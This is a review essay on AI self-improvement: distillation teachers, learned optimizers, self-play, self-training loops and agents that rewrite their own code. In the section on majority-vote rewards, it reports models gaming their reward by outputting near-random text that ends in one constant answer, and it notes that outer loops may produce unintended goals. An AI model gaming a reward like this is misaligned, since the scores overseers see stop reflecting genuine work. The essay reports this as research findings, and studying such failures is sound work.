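*Residual Advantage* (Chen and Pang, 2026) provides a comparison that is harder to skew by choosing what to count. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, a 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 27.45% on three mathematics tests after on-policy distillation. With GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the student averaged 27.49% but had to write eight times as many attempts. A 4-billion-parameter student did better with GRPO, averaging 35.83% against 34.61% with distillation. The count of attempts leaves out the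 teacher's grading, and the paper reports no running times.

Developers have adopted the method on a large scale. According to VESSL AI, a computing infrastructure company, the technical report on DeepSeek-V4 describes replacing one of the model's reinforcement-learning stages entirely with on-policy distillation, mainly to combine the abilities of several expert models. Because many teachers then serve one student, breaking even depends on whether the experts were worth training for other reasons.

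### Preparing the teacher for a student's mistakes

The teachers in on-policy distillation learned to solve problems from scratch, but they have to grade attempts that may already have gone wrong. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter teacher to work from such attempts. They cut off a student's attempts partway through and had the teacher finish them without deleting anything, rewarding it only if the final answer was correct. For comparison, they gave another copy of the teacher the same amount of reinforcement learning on whole problems.

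Each teacher then trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters in two ways. In the first, the teacher only graded the student's attempts. In the second, it could also take over up to twice per attempt, for at most 256 tokens, at points where it would have reconsidered with a word like "wait" but the student probably would not have. The table shows average percentage accuracy on eight mathematics tests.

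| Teacher | Teacher alone, from the start | Teacher finishing student attempts | Student, grading only | Student, with takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.80 | 53.66 | 39.96 | 45.33 |
| Trained on whole problems | 61.60 | 54.15 | 39.37 | 45.35 |
| Trained on unfinished attempts | 60.20 | 56.70 | 41.26 | 47.65 |

Training the teacher on whole problems raised its own score on them by 3.8 points but did not help its students. Training it on unfinished attempts raised the students' scores by about 2 points. The paper's main comparison shows a much larger gap, 47.65% against 39.37%, but about 6 of those 8.3 points come from the takeovers, which help with any of the three teachers.

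The prepared teacher also worked for a student with 0.6 billion parameters whose attempts it had never seen, though it beat the best alternative by only 1.15 points. Because this student needs less compute to train, reusing the teacher on it does less to offset the compute spent preparing the teacher than reuse on a student that needs more.

Training the 1.7-billion-parameter student took 16.42 GPU-hours with the prepared teacher and 18.75 with the best alternative. These figures exclude preparing the teacher, which wrote about 33,000 continuations in the process and could plausibly have taken 100 GPU-hours. At that figure, the saving of 2.33 GPU-hours per student would offset the preparation after 43 students. The student's higher accuracy is a better reason to prepare a teacher, unless further training of the student could have achieved it with less compute.

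Chen and Pang let the teacher learn alongside its student. Their method starts from reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the final answer and every token of an attempt receives the same credit A. The teacher then redistributes this credit:

$$A_t = A + \lambda\,(d_t - \bar d\,)$$

Here d<sub>t</sub> measures how much more the teacher favours the student's token over the student's other options than the student does, and d̄ is its average over the attempt. The average credit therefore stays at A, so the teacher cannot override the checker's result for the attempt as a whole. This method raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 3.6 points over reinforcement learning alone.

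In a second version, the teacher also trains on each batch of the student's attempts, using the checker's verdicts. Students gained another 1.0 to 1.5 points, while the teachers became 0.8 to 2.3 points worse at solving problems themselves. This agrees with Sundaram and colleagues' finding that teaching and solving can improve separately. The extra training did not clearly widen the range of problems the students could solve, as pass@8 rose in four of twelve comparisons and fell in six.

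Both methods reward the teacher using correct answers as a proxy for the student's improvement, so they don't need the many student training runs that made SOAR compute-intensive.

### Where a trained teacher has the advantage

A developer with access to a stronger model should usually start with distillation, using a quick, small-scale test to choose which available model suits the student. In these experiments, the choice of teacher made a difference of up to 29 points, while special preparation made a difference of about 2, although the students and tests differed. Preparing a teacher makes sense when it will train many students. A developer with no stronger model and only one student to train should, by default, spend the compute on the student.

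That default fails when more compute no longer helps the student. On SOAR's hard problems, four times as many attempts helped much less than the teacher's exercises did, so measuring the saving in GPU-hours would understate their value. Developers of the strongest model in a field face a similar limit with distillation, because they have no better model to copy and on-policy distillation rewards the student for behaving like its teacher, not for surpassing it. A teacher rewarded for its student's improvement does not have this built-in limit and may even be weaker than the student.

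In a chain, each model may teach only one successor, so the compute saved on that one student must exceed C. The model has to be trained as a solver anyway, so C includes only the extra compute for learning to teach. Suppose training a model takes 10,000 GPU-hours and learning to teach adds 1,000. If the successor would also take 10,000 GPU-hours without a teacher, teaching must cut that by more than 10%. If it would take 30,000, a cut of just over 3% is enough.

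## Can a learning algorithm improve itself?

A chain of language models might need separate training for solving problems and for teaching. A system that learns how to learn might avoid this, because each improvement could help it make the next one. Researchers have built such systems since the 1990s, but only a few of these systems used their improved learning rule to improve the rule further.

### Undoing changes that don't pay off

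*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes the success-story algorithm, which lets a learner change its own learning rule and undoes any change that does not lead to a higher rate of reward. The clock runs throughout the learner's single life, during learning as well as acting, so a change that brings more reward may not be worth keeping if it takes very long to work out.

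Before each change, the program saves the old settings on a stack, from which it removes the newest item first. Now and then it runs a check. Tags on the stack mark earlier checks, and each records the time and the total reward at that point. The program calculates the average reward per step since the latest tag and compares it with the average since the tag before that, or since the start if there is no earlier tag. If the first average is higher, the program keeps the changes and adds a new tag. Otherwise it undoes every change since the latest tag, removes that tag and repeats the comparison with the tags that remain.

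In the following invented example, the learner makes one change after each of the first three checks.

| Time | Total reward | Average reward per step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | No tag yet | Add a tag, then make change A |
| 200 | 25 | Since A: 15/100 = 0.150. Since the start: 25/200 = 0.125 | Keep A, then make change B |
| 300 | 33 | Since B: 8/100 = 0.080. Since A: 23/200 = 0.115 | Undo B |
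| | | Since A: 0.115. Since the start: 33/300 = 0.110 | Keep A, then make change C |
| 400 | 35 | Since C: 2/100 = 0.020. Since A: 25/300 = 0.083 | Undo C |
| | | Since A: 0.083. Since the start: 35/400 = 0.088 | Undo A |

If t₁, t₂, …, tₙ are the times of the tags that survive a check at time t, they satisfy

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(t_n)}{t-t_n}$$

Change A gets credit for all the reward that came after it, including reward that later changes brought in. A change that only makes later changes better can therefore survive, as long as the benefit arrives before a check removes it. The same accounting can also remove a change unfairly. Change A passed two checks and was then removed after a bad stretch that it may not have caused, for example because the tasks had become harder. The program can't rerun the learner's life without a given change, so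 it has to judge each change from a single history.

A rising reward rate does not always mean that learning is accelerating. A player who scores a little more per hour every day is learning, but possibly at a constant pace. A rising reward rate does mean accelerating learning if the reward comes from solving problems and the time measured includes the search for solutions. Schmidhuber and colleagues' maze experiment comes close to meeting these conditions. A search procedure tried short programs that steered an agent through a maze to several goals. After each success, it raised the probability of the instructions in the successful program.

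Without this adjustment, the search needed 27.8 million steps to find all seven goals once. With it, the search completed 40 rounds, each with four to seven goals, in a total of 1.82 million steps, and adding the undo rule reduced this to 0.87 million. The rule kept only 63 changes, compared with 996 without it. It helped most after the agent reached the fifth goal, when the probabilities had become too specialised towards that goal's shortest solution. Undoing some of the changes made the sixth goal easier to find.

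In a second experiment, the learner also controlled how it changed itself. It chose its instructions at random according to a table of probabilities, and one instruction could raise any probability in the table, including its own. Another let the learner postpone the next check. The tasks were to compute x + y, then x + y − z, and then the second, fourth and eighth powers of x + y − z. The learner mastered the eighth power after about 100 million attempts, while random search would have needed around 10¹⁷. It made about 500,000 changes to itself, of which about 200 were still in place at the end. It began modifying itself much more often soon after the start, and much less often once little was left to learn.

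Random search is a weak comparison because it did not have the easier tasks to build on. The experiment has no control with a fixed learning rule and the same sequence of tasks, so we can't tell how much the self-modification contributed. Schmidhuber and colleagues also note that their method cannot guarantee that the reward rate will keep rising, or predict how fast improvement will come.

### Optimizers that learn

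Later researchers turned to a narrower part of learning: the optimizer, which is the rule that updates a neural network's weights. A learned optimizer replaces the usual product of step size and gradient with the output of a small neural network U, whose own weights are ω:

$$\theta' = \theta - U\big(\nabla L(\theta), \dots;\, \omega\big)$$

The dots stand for further inputs, such as running averages of past gradients and the fraction of training completed. The same small network typically computes the update for every weight, so an optimizer trained on small models can also be applied to large ones.

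The outer loop searches for the ω that produces models with the lowest loss. Tracing the effect of ω through thousands of updates tends to produce very unstable gradients, so researchers often add random noise ε to ω and measure the resulting loss. If a model reaches a loss of 2.0 with ω + ε and 2.2 with ω − ε, the outer loop moves ω a little in the direction of ε. Averaging over many such pairs gives a usable gradient, but each pair requires two full or partial training runs.

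Adam, a hand-written rule, usually turns this gradient into an update of ω, but a learned optimizer could do it too. A learned optimizer, unlike a digit reader, learns the skill that the next round of training needs.

In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) took a learned optimizer that had been trained on about 6,000 small problems and used it to train new optimizers from scratch. It did about as well as Adam, a hand-designed optimizer, for 10,000 updates, and then its performance got worse. The runs it was trained on had also lasted 10,000 updates, so it had probably never been trained on longer ones. Matching Adam was notable because training an optimizer was unlike any of the problems it was trained on, but using a learned optimizer to train the next generation has no advantage if it is no better than Adam.

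### Ten optimizers that trained one another

A year later, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) trained learned optimizers without a hand-written one, in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*. They started with ten learned optimizers whose weights were random, so none could train anything well. They trained each one on a large collection of small problems, such as classifying images and modelling language, and used an optimizer from the same group to update its weights.

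About every three hours, the program picked two of the ten and compared them on 100 of these problems. It kept the better one's weights and the optimizer that had been training it. Half the time, it then replaced that trainer with a different one chosen at random. One time in ten, it also changed how many steps of a practice run came before each update, choosing between 200 and 800. The process ran for 10 days on 500,000 processor cores, using 120 million core-hours.

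At first the optimizers learned slowly or diverged (their weights grew uncontrollably). After several days they were about as good as Adam with one fixed step size for all problems. As they got better at training, they trained one another faster, and their learning curves became steeper. By the end they outperformed Adam even when the researchers tuned its step size for each problem.

This is acceleration in the strict sense. Learning sped up during the run because the learners had improved, and it did not require a larger computer cluster. Metz and colleagues describe the system as one of the first in machine learning to speed up its own learning by training itself.

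However, a group that starts with random trainers has to begin slowly, and much of its later acceleration may be the group catching up with what a hand-written rule could do from the start. Testing this would have required training a similar group with Adam and comparing the curves. The paper compares the optimizers with Adam only on the practice problems, not as trainers of other optimizers, so self-training may have been slower overall than training with Adam. Competition among the ten optimizers also contributed to the acceleration, since the program regularly replaced weak optimizers with copies of better ones.

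The final comparison with Adam used the same kinds of problems the optimizers had been trained on, so it doesn't show whether they would do well on other kinds. The experiment also ended after 10 days, too soon to tell whether the acceleration would have continued. The paper reports no second run that started with the finished optimizers as trainers.

### Do learned optimizers work on larger models?

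A learned optimizer is of little use if it works only on the problems it was trained on. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *VeLO* by training on a much larger scale, with many kinds of small models and about 4,000 TPU-months of compute (a TPU is Google's processor for machine learning). VeLO needs no tuning, and it trained faster than Adam with a tuned step size on all 83 small test problems. On about half of them, Adam needed more than four times as many updates to reach the same loss.

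VeLO's outer loop scored only the loss at the end of each practice run, so VeLO may let a model's loss stall or rise midway and then lower it sharply just before the end. Nobody programmed this behaviour, and outer loops might produce unintended goals in the same way.

VeLO's advantage disappeared on models unlike those it had been trained on. It fell behind on models with more than about 500 million parameters, and on an 8-billion-parameter language model it was unstable and did worse than an untuned, hand-designed optimizer. It also became unreliable in runs of more than 200,000 updates. In one reinforcement-learning test, VeLO trained a simulated four-legged robot, which learned only to stand still.

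*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) retested VeLO on a separate set of standard training problems. VeLO did not reach lower losses or train faster than ordinary optimizers with default settings. This makes its training, which took 4,000 TPU-months, hard to justify. Even if VeLO halved the compute needed for every later run, it would save that much only after being used on runs that would otherwise have taken 8,000 TPU-months in total.

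VeLO also failed when Metz and colleagues used it to train another VeLO on about 4,000 machines. The training quickly diverged. VeLO did train the simpler optimizer from 2020, which kept improving throughout. In smaller tests, it often matched or beat Adam at training other optimizers, but not a thoroughly tuned hand-designed rule. The researchers concluded that self-improving optimizers were out of reach for now.

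This seems to conflict with the experiment in which ten optimizers successfully trained themselves. One possible explanation is that those optimizers kept changing while they trained one another, and the program could replace a trainer that did badly. VeLO did not change, and its design was much more complicated than the optimizers it had practised on. A learning rule that is good at ordinary problems may therefore still be bad at producing its successor.

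### Better results from less training

Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, trained an optimizer in 4.5 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 2.9 million TPU-hours for VeLO. Its training used only tiny networks that classified 8-by-8-pixel images, but it stayed stable on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than those networks. On that model it beat VeLO and AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and was competitive with Muon, a newer hand-designed optimizer. When training an image classifier, it reached VeLO's final loss in about half as many updates.

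Moudgil and colleagues achieved this by giving the optimizer less to learn. VeLO had to learn both the direction and the size of every update. Celo2 rescales each update to a standard size and leaves the user to tune the step size. For most of a model's weights, it also uses a calculation from Muon that evens out each update so that a few directions don't dominate. Human researchers made both changes, so the reduction in compute came from their design work rather than from optimizers training better successors.

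The outer loop in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* by Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) draws even more on hand-designed rules. Their method, ELO, first rewards the learned optimizer for imitating an expert such as Muon. It then gradually shifts the reward to the loss the optimizer achieves, so that the optimizer can eventually surpass the expert. Learned optimizers tend to fail late in a run, so ELO also saves the point in a practice run where the loss was lowest and often restarts from there. Without the expert, these restarts made training unstable.

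ELO took less than 7 GPU-hours. When applied to Celo2's design, it beat AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters it still improved on Celo2, but Muon had the lowest loss. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers handle changes in model size less well than the best hand-designed ones.

This kind of optimizer takes so little compute to train that saving even a small part of one large training run makes up for it. But low training compute is not enough for a loop in which optimizers improve one another. ELO updates its learned optimizer with AdamW, so the learned optimizer does not help produce the next one. Using the learned optimizer instead of AdamW in that step would speed up only a few GPU-hours of work, and people would still have to do the design work that brought most of the progress.

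A language model could take over some of that design work. In *GradReason* by Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 examined an image classifier's weights and gradients after every ten passes through the data. It then wrote a program that could replace some of the next passes with a direct change to the weights. A check on held-out images rejected changes that made the classifier noticeably worse. Runs with Opus used 32.8% fewer passes than the standard 80, and their accuracy was 0.31 percentage points lower.

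The benefit is smaller than that saving suggests, because ordinary training with a correspondingly shorter schedule reached almost the same accuracy. Waiting for the model's answers also took longer than the processor time it saved. In every run, Opus selected a known technique, averaging recent versions of the weights. A fixed rule that applied the same technique saved 25.0% of the passes, while a rule based on other published ideas saved 5.4%. Opus had therefore selected a useful method without being prompted to, but it started afresh in every run and did not build on earlier ones.

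### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

An optimizer turns a gradient into a parameter update, but the gradient depends on the loss, and choosing a good loss is much of the difficulty in reinforcement learning. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Oh, Kemaev and colleagues trained a neural network to define that loss and called the learned rule DiscoRL.

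Besides choosing actions, a reinforcement-learning agent usually learns to predict something useful, such as how much more reward it will receive. In a hand-written algorithm, people decide what the predictions mean and how the agent should correct them. Agents in DiscoRL also output predictions with no assigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, receives an agent's predictions and rewards and computes the loss the agent should reduce.

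The meta-network starts with random weights, so the agents at first learn by a random rule. The outer loop then repeats the following steps:

1. A large population of agents plays, each in its own environment, and all of them update themselves with the loss from the shared meta-network.
2. The program measures how well they do after these updates.
3. It estimates how a small change to each of the meta-network's weights would have improved their performance, and adjusts the weights accordingly.

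Over many repetitions, the agents learned faster and reached higher scores. The meta-network also determined what the free predictions represented. Some anticipated large rewards, or how undecided the agent would soon be about its next action.

Oh and colleagues first used 57 Atari video games, a standard test for such agents, to produce a learning rule called Disco57. According to davidlxu (2026), in *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, Disco57 scored 13.86 on these games, higher than earlier hand-designed rules. The score is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. Atari scores are usually scaled so that 0 represents random play and 1 represents a human player.

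The rule had been learned from those games, so its performance elsewhere is a stricter test. Disco57 worked well without any adjustment on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and in other environments with quite different images and controls. It could also train agents with many more parameters than those used to discover it. The researchers then learned a new rule, Disco103, from the Atari games, ProcGen and a collection of three-dimensional tasks. It did better than Disco57 in environments new to both. An earlier rule, from Oh and colleagues' *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), was trained only on toy problems and played Atari games with some success but did not set records.

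Performance improved with the number, variety and difficulty of the environments, and with the total amount of experience. This suggests a way to keep improving the rule, but each improvement requires more environments and more compute. DiscoRL is a strong example of a learned learning rule, but it does not speed up its own improvement, because the rule trains agents to play games, and their skill at games serves only to measure how good the rule is.

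### Learning to improve between attempts

A language model can also adapt without changing its weights, by revising its instructions after each attempt at a task. In most such systems, people write the revision procedure. In *Meta-TTL*, Lou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the procedure instead.

In the inner loop, an agent attempts the same task several times, starting over each time. After every attempt, a second language model reads what happened and rewrites the agent's instructions. The second model has its own instructions for diagnosing failures and giving advice, and the outer loop improves those. A language model studies a series of attempts and proposes a new version, which the program adopts only if agents improve more with it than with the current version on a set of validation tasks.

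The score gives more weight to later attempts:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} k\, J_k}{J_{\max} \sum_{k=1}^{K} k}$$

Here J<sub>k</sub> is the result of attempt k out of K, and J<sub>max</sub> is the best possible result. An agent that gets 0, 50 and then 100 points out of 100 scores 0.67, while one that gets 100, 50 and then 0 scores 0.33, although both average 50. The score therefore favours improvement, but an agent that does well from the start also scores highly.

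Lou and colleagues tested Meta-TTL on text adventure games, with six attempts per game. Gemini 3 Flash played, and GPT-5 rewrote its instructions. The table shows average scores over five runs.

| Method | Three games used in training | Three new games |
|---|---|---|
| No learning between attempts | 0.195 | 0.228 |
| Hand-written reflection (Reflexion) | 0.173 | 0.241 |
| Meta-TTL's design with untrained instructions | 0.215 | 0.286 |
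| Best competing method (EvoTest) | 0.323 | 0.325 |
| Meta-TTL | 0.396 | 0.414 |

On the new games, training the instructions raised the score from 0.286 to 0.414 with the same two models, so most of the improvement over no learning came from a better procedure. Meta-TTL's lead also grew with each attempt. Reflecting on past attempts does not always help, since the hand-written method did slightly worse than no learning on the training games. The size of Meta-TTL's advantage is uncertain because there were only three new games, and EvoTest did almost as well on one of them. Meta-TTL also had the highest average scores on unfamiliar websites and in a new area of customer service, so the procedure was not limited to games.

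After training, Lou and colleagues freeze the second model's instructions, so an agent can improve over six attempts at one game but approaches the next game with the same procedure. Unlike agents that rewrite their own code, Meta-TTL never uses its improved procedure to improve that procedure further.

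## Do repeated rounds of teaching accelerate or level off?

Only scores for each round can show whether repeated teaching accelerates. SOAR's second promotion took longer than its first. Most studies that publish round-by-round scores show a similar slowdown, with a large gain at the start, then smaller gains, then a plateau or a decline.

### Models that write their own problems

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, started with two copies of a language model and no training problems. One copy, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and the other, the Solver, answers each question ten times. Nobody supplies correct answers, so the program treats the Solver's most frequent answer as correct. If p is the share of attempts that agree with it, the Challenger's reward is

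$$r = \max\left(0,\; 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| - \frac{c}{B}\right)$$

where B is the number of questions in the batch and c is the size of the group of similarly worded questions to which this one belongs. Before the deduction for repetition, a question earns 1 if five of the ten attempts agree, 0.6 if seven do and 0 if all ten do. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the program keeps those on which three to seven attempts agree. The Solver trains on these, with a reward of 1 for the majority answer and 0 for any other. In the next round, the Challenger trains against the improved Solver.

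The table shows the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Solver on seven mathematics tests. It also includes a version in which one model plays both roles.

| Round | Two models: score | Gain | Majority answers that were correct | One model: score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.6 | – | – | 42.6 | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | +5.5 | 71% | 47.3 | +4.7 |
| 2 | 48.4 | +0.4 | 56% | 47.0 | −0.4 |
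| 3 | 49.1 | +0.7 | 49% | 45.6 | −1.4 |
| 4 | 46.5 | −2.6 | 42% | 43.9 | −1.7 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. The gains in rounds two and three are hard to distinguish from noise, since the score for round three is 49.9 in the paper's main results but 49.1 elsewhere. A Solver trained on questions from an untrained Challenger reached 45.0, so a good part of the first gain did not depend on the Challenger learning to teach.

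The Challenger did learn to write harder questions. The Solver from round one answered 59% of that round's questions correctly, but only 47% of those from round three. Harder questions also made the majority vote less reliable, but Huang and colleagues found that this can't fully explain the models' decline. A model with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline after the first round, when 71% of its majority answers were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when only 49% of its majority answers were correct. They suspect that training only on self-written text also narrows what a model produces.

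The version with one model peaked in the first round, and its majority answers were less accurate from the start. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. This could be a serious weakness in a chain, where the same model learns and then teaches.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) also uses one model for both roles, but its tasks are about computer programs, such as predicting a program's output. Running the program determines the correct answer, so a wrong majority cannot mislead the solver. The proposer gets a higher reward for tasks that the solver rarely gets right, as long as it sometimes succeeds, and the solver is rewarded for correct answers.

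In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters this way. The models' entropy collapsed, but their accuracy did not. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so a model with low entropy keeps making similar attempts. With few attempts per problem, the trained models solved more problems than the originals. With many attempts, the originals did slightly better, although the difference was not statistically significant. Training therefore seems to have made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach.

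Chae and colleagues also argue that this kind of self-play can never go beyond the original model's range, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce attempts the model makes. But a language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so in practice the limit depends on which attempts turn up during training. Training on easier problems can make a rare solution likely enough to turn up, as SOAR's exercises did.

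### A loop that levels off without collapsing

*On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) ran its loop for 20 rounds with Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model. Given only the names of topics, such as abstract algebra, the model writes a question, a line of reasoning and an answer for each. The program keeps the question if the model reaches the same answer again in a fresh context and when the question is reworded. It drops questions for which the student already gives that answer every time.

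A teacher then grades the student's attempts token by token, as in on-policy distillation. Teacher and student start as the same model, but the teacher sees the reasoning and the answer in its prompt. After every update, the program moves the teacher's weights 5% of the way towards the student's. The teacher gradually gains what the student has learned, and it can also write and check the next round's questions.

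The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, when the model answers without reasoning first.

| Rounds completed | MMLU (%) | Average gain per round since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5 | – |
| 3 | 43.1 | +1.9 |
| 7 | 47.7 | +1.2 |
| 12 | 46.2 | −0.3 |
| 20 | 46.2 | 0.0 |

The gains shrank and then stopped, but the model kept most of what it had learned. Averaging the weights was essential, as accuracy reached only 38.1% when the teacher copied the student's weights in full after every update. The method also tolerates wrong answers well, because the teacher uses the answer as a hint and can still favour a different step. When Sick and colleagues switched off the filters and replaced 75% of the answers with wrong ones, the result fell by 1.9 points, compared with 5.7 points for a student trained directly on the answers.

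The best stopping point was round seven, but finding it required MMLU's answer key. The number of rounds is also a poor basis for comparing systems, because rounds differ in size. Seven rounds of 285 questions total about 2,000, while R-Zero's Challenger writes 8,000 candidate questions in a single round.

### Agreement as a reward

R-Zero's decline is hard to explain because the questions and the Solver change together. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) kept the problems fixed and studied the majority-vote reward on its own. A 7-billion-parameter model attempted each problem 32 times and earned a reward for every attempt that matched its most common answer.

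At first this worked about as well as training on the true answers. On two of three problem collections, the model reached essentially the same peak accuracy. On the third, DAPO, which has about 17,000 competition problems, test accuracy rose for 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while training on the true answers kept improving accuracy gradually. When accuracy collapsed, the model's reward jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same answer to every problem.

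Giving the same answer every time earns the highest possible reward. The average reward is 0.63 if 20 of 32 attempts agree on the right answer, but 1 if all 32 end in "0". *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that correctly worked out that a chemistry problem required 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same with a physics problem about a wheel.

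In *Co-rewarding* (2025), training collapsed on both problem collections tested under three methods in which the model generates its own rewards. Training stayed stable when answers to a reworded question were used to check answers to the original, and vice versa. Adding the reworded questions to the training data did not prevent the collapse on its own. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about when training without correct answers works. Shafayat and colleagues recommend testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers and stopping training when its score peaks. This preserves the gain but doesn't allow further rounds.

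### The gap between producing and judging answers

A model can learn from its own output if it judges answers better than it produces them. It writes many answers, keeps the ones it considers correct and trains on those. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the possible gain the generation–verification gap. Slightly simplified, it is

$$\mathrm{gap}(f, g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

where J(f) is the accuracy of model f's answers and J(f<sub>g</sub>) is the accuracy of the answers that remain after verifier g has filtered them. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. If training reproduces the filtered answers faithfully, the gap is what the model gains in that round.

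Suppose 50% of a model's answers are right, 30% contain slips and 20% contain errors that the model can't detect. When it checks its work, it rejects two thirds of the slips and accepts everything else. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 50 right ones, 20 with undetected errors and 10 with slips, so 62.5% of the kept answers are right. After training on them, the model makes fewer slips, so the next check has fewer of them to remove. The table compares this with an outside checker that rejects two thirds of each kind of error.

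| Round | Checks its own answers | Gain | Outside checker | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | – | 50.0% | – |
| 1 | 62.5% | +12.5 | 75.0% | +25.0 |
| 2 | 68.2% | +5.7 | 90.0% | +15.0 |
| 3 | 70.3% | +2.1 | 96.4% | +6.4 |
| 4 | 71.1% | +0.7 | 98.8% | +2.4 |

On its own, the model can never exceed 71.4% correct, the share it reaches once all the slips are gone. Its believed errors grow from 20% of its answers to almost 29% because they pass every check it makes. The outside checker removes this limit. Its gains also shrink, but only because few errors remain on these problems, and harder problems would give it more to correct.

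The experimental results resemble the left half of the table. Song and colleagues repeated the process on school-level word problems with models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size. Models pretrained with more compute closed a larger share of the distance to a perfect score in a single round, but they did not get more useful rounds. Pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, which fits a model that becomes more consistent while losing some rare correct answers.

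The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions it was below one percentage point, since a model that can't produce the right answer can hardly identify it either. On small sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model was right 8.8% of the time, and filtering its own answers added 17.0 percentage points. Smaller versions gained nothing, even though checking a sudoku is easier than solving one.

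A stronger verifier widened the gap, while a stronger answering model narrowed it because its mistakes were harder to spot. A chain of teaching can therefore continue only if the models get better at judging answers as well as solving problems, or if new information comes from outside.

Checking answers does not guarantee useful questions, though. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), one model writes theorems and another proves them in a formal language, so a computer can check every proof. When the writer's reward depended only on how the prover performed, the theorems got worse in long runs, a problem that shorter runs had not revealed. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes how questions can also become repetitive. A penalty like R-Zero's compares the wording of questions within one batch, so it misses types of question that return in later rounds and questions that require the same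 reasoning in different words.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent is a language model plus a program that gives the model tools and instructions. The agent can edit that program, and a better program may make the agent better at editing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system on this idea in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, keeping the language model unchanged.

The system starts with one simple agent and keeps an archive of all working versions. In each iteration it picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent examines its own failures on programming tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new version. After 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the best agent had more precise editing tools and made several attempts before choosing among them. The table compares it with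 the original agent on two programming benchmarks, including tests with other language models.

| Agent improved on | Tested on | Original | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
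| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

To test whether the agents had also become better at improving other agents, the researchers ran a version in which the original agent made every modification. That version improved early but soon leveled off, while the full system kept improving. This suggests that the later agents were better at modifying code, though a more direct test would give the original and final agents the same program to improve. Progress was also uneven, as the best agent's ancestors at iterations 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents.

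The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine still could not edit the hand-written procedure for deciding what to improve. The design also assumed that an agent that gets better at its task gets better at modifying itself, which is plausible when the task is programming but not when it is writing poetry. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the part that solves tasks and the part that makes improvements into one program, and let the system edit both.

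The researchers tested the system on programming, reviewing research papers, designing rewards for robots and grading solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems. On programming, it gained about as much as the earlier system. The researchers then took agents that had developed on paper reviews and robot rewards and had them produce agents for grading mathematics, which they did well. In a further test, nearly all of the benefit came from the part that makes the improvements, which had acquired a lasting memory and a way of tracking results. That part had therefore become better at improving agents, and the skill carried over to a new domain.

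Improvements from one run could also add to those of a later run in another domain. But Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement, because the tasks, the language model, the evaluation and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents all stayed fixed. A transferred improver gives the next run a better start, but that doesn't show that each improver produces its successor faster than the last one did.

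### Four rounds of automated post-training

Rewriting an agent's code takes far less compute than training a language model. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) automated the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model for a public NVIDIA logic-puzzle contest. In each of four rounds, eight identical agents ran experiments. One repeated the standard recipe to measure noise, and the other seven tried different changes to the data or training. Another agent then rewrote the search policy, the instructions on what to try next.

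The system's contest score rose from round to round and ended at 0.86, which ranked 8th among about 4,000 entries. The top human entry scored 0.87. Every round restarted from the same base model and code, and only the search policy and a record of findings carried over. The puzzle-solving models were never used as the researchers, so the system was not a chain of models teaching one another.

In an earlier design, specialised agents built on one another's unfinished work. It failed because unnoticed variation accumulated along with the intended changes, and the same could happen in a chain of AI teachers.

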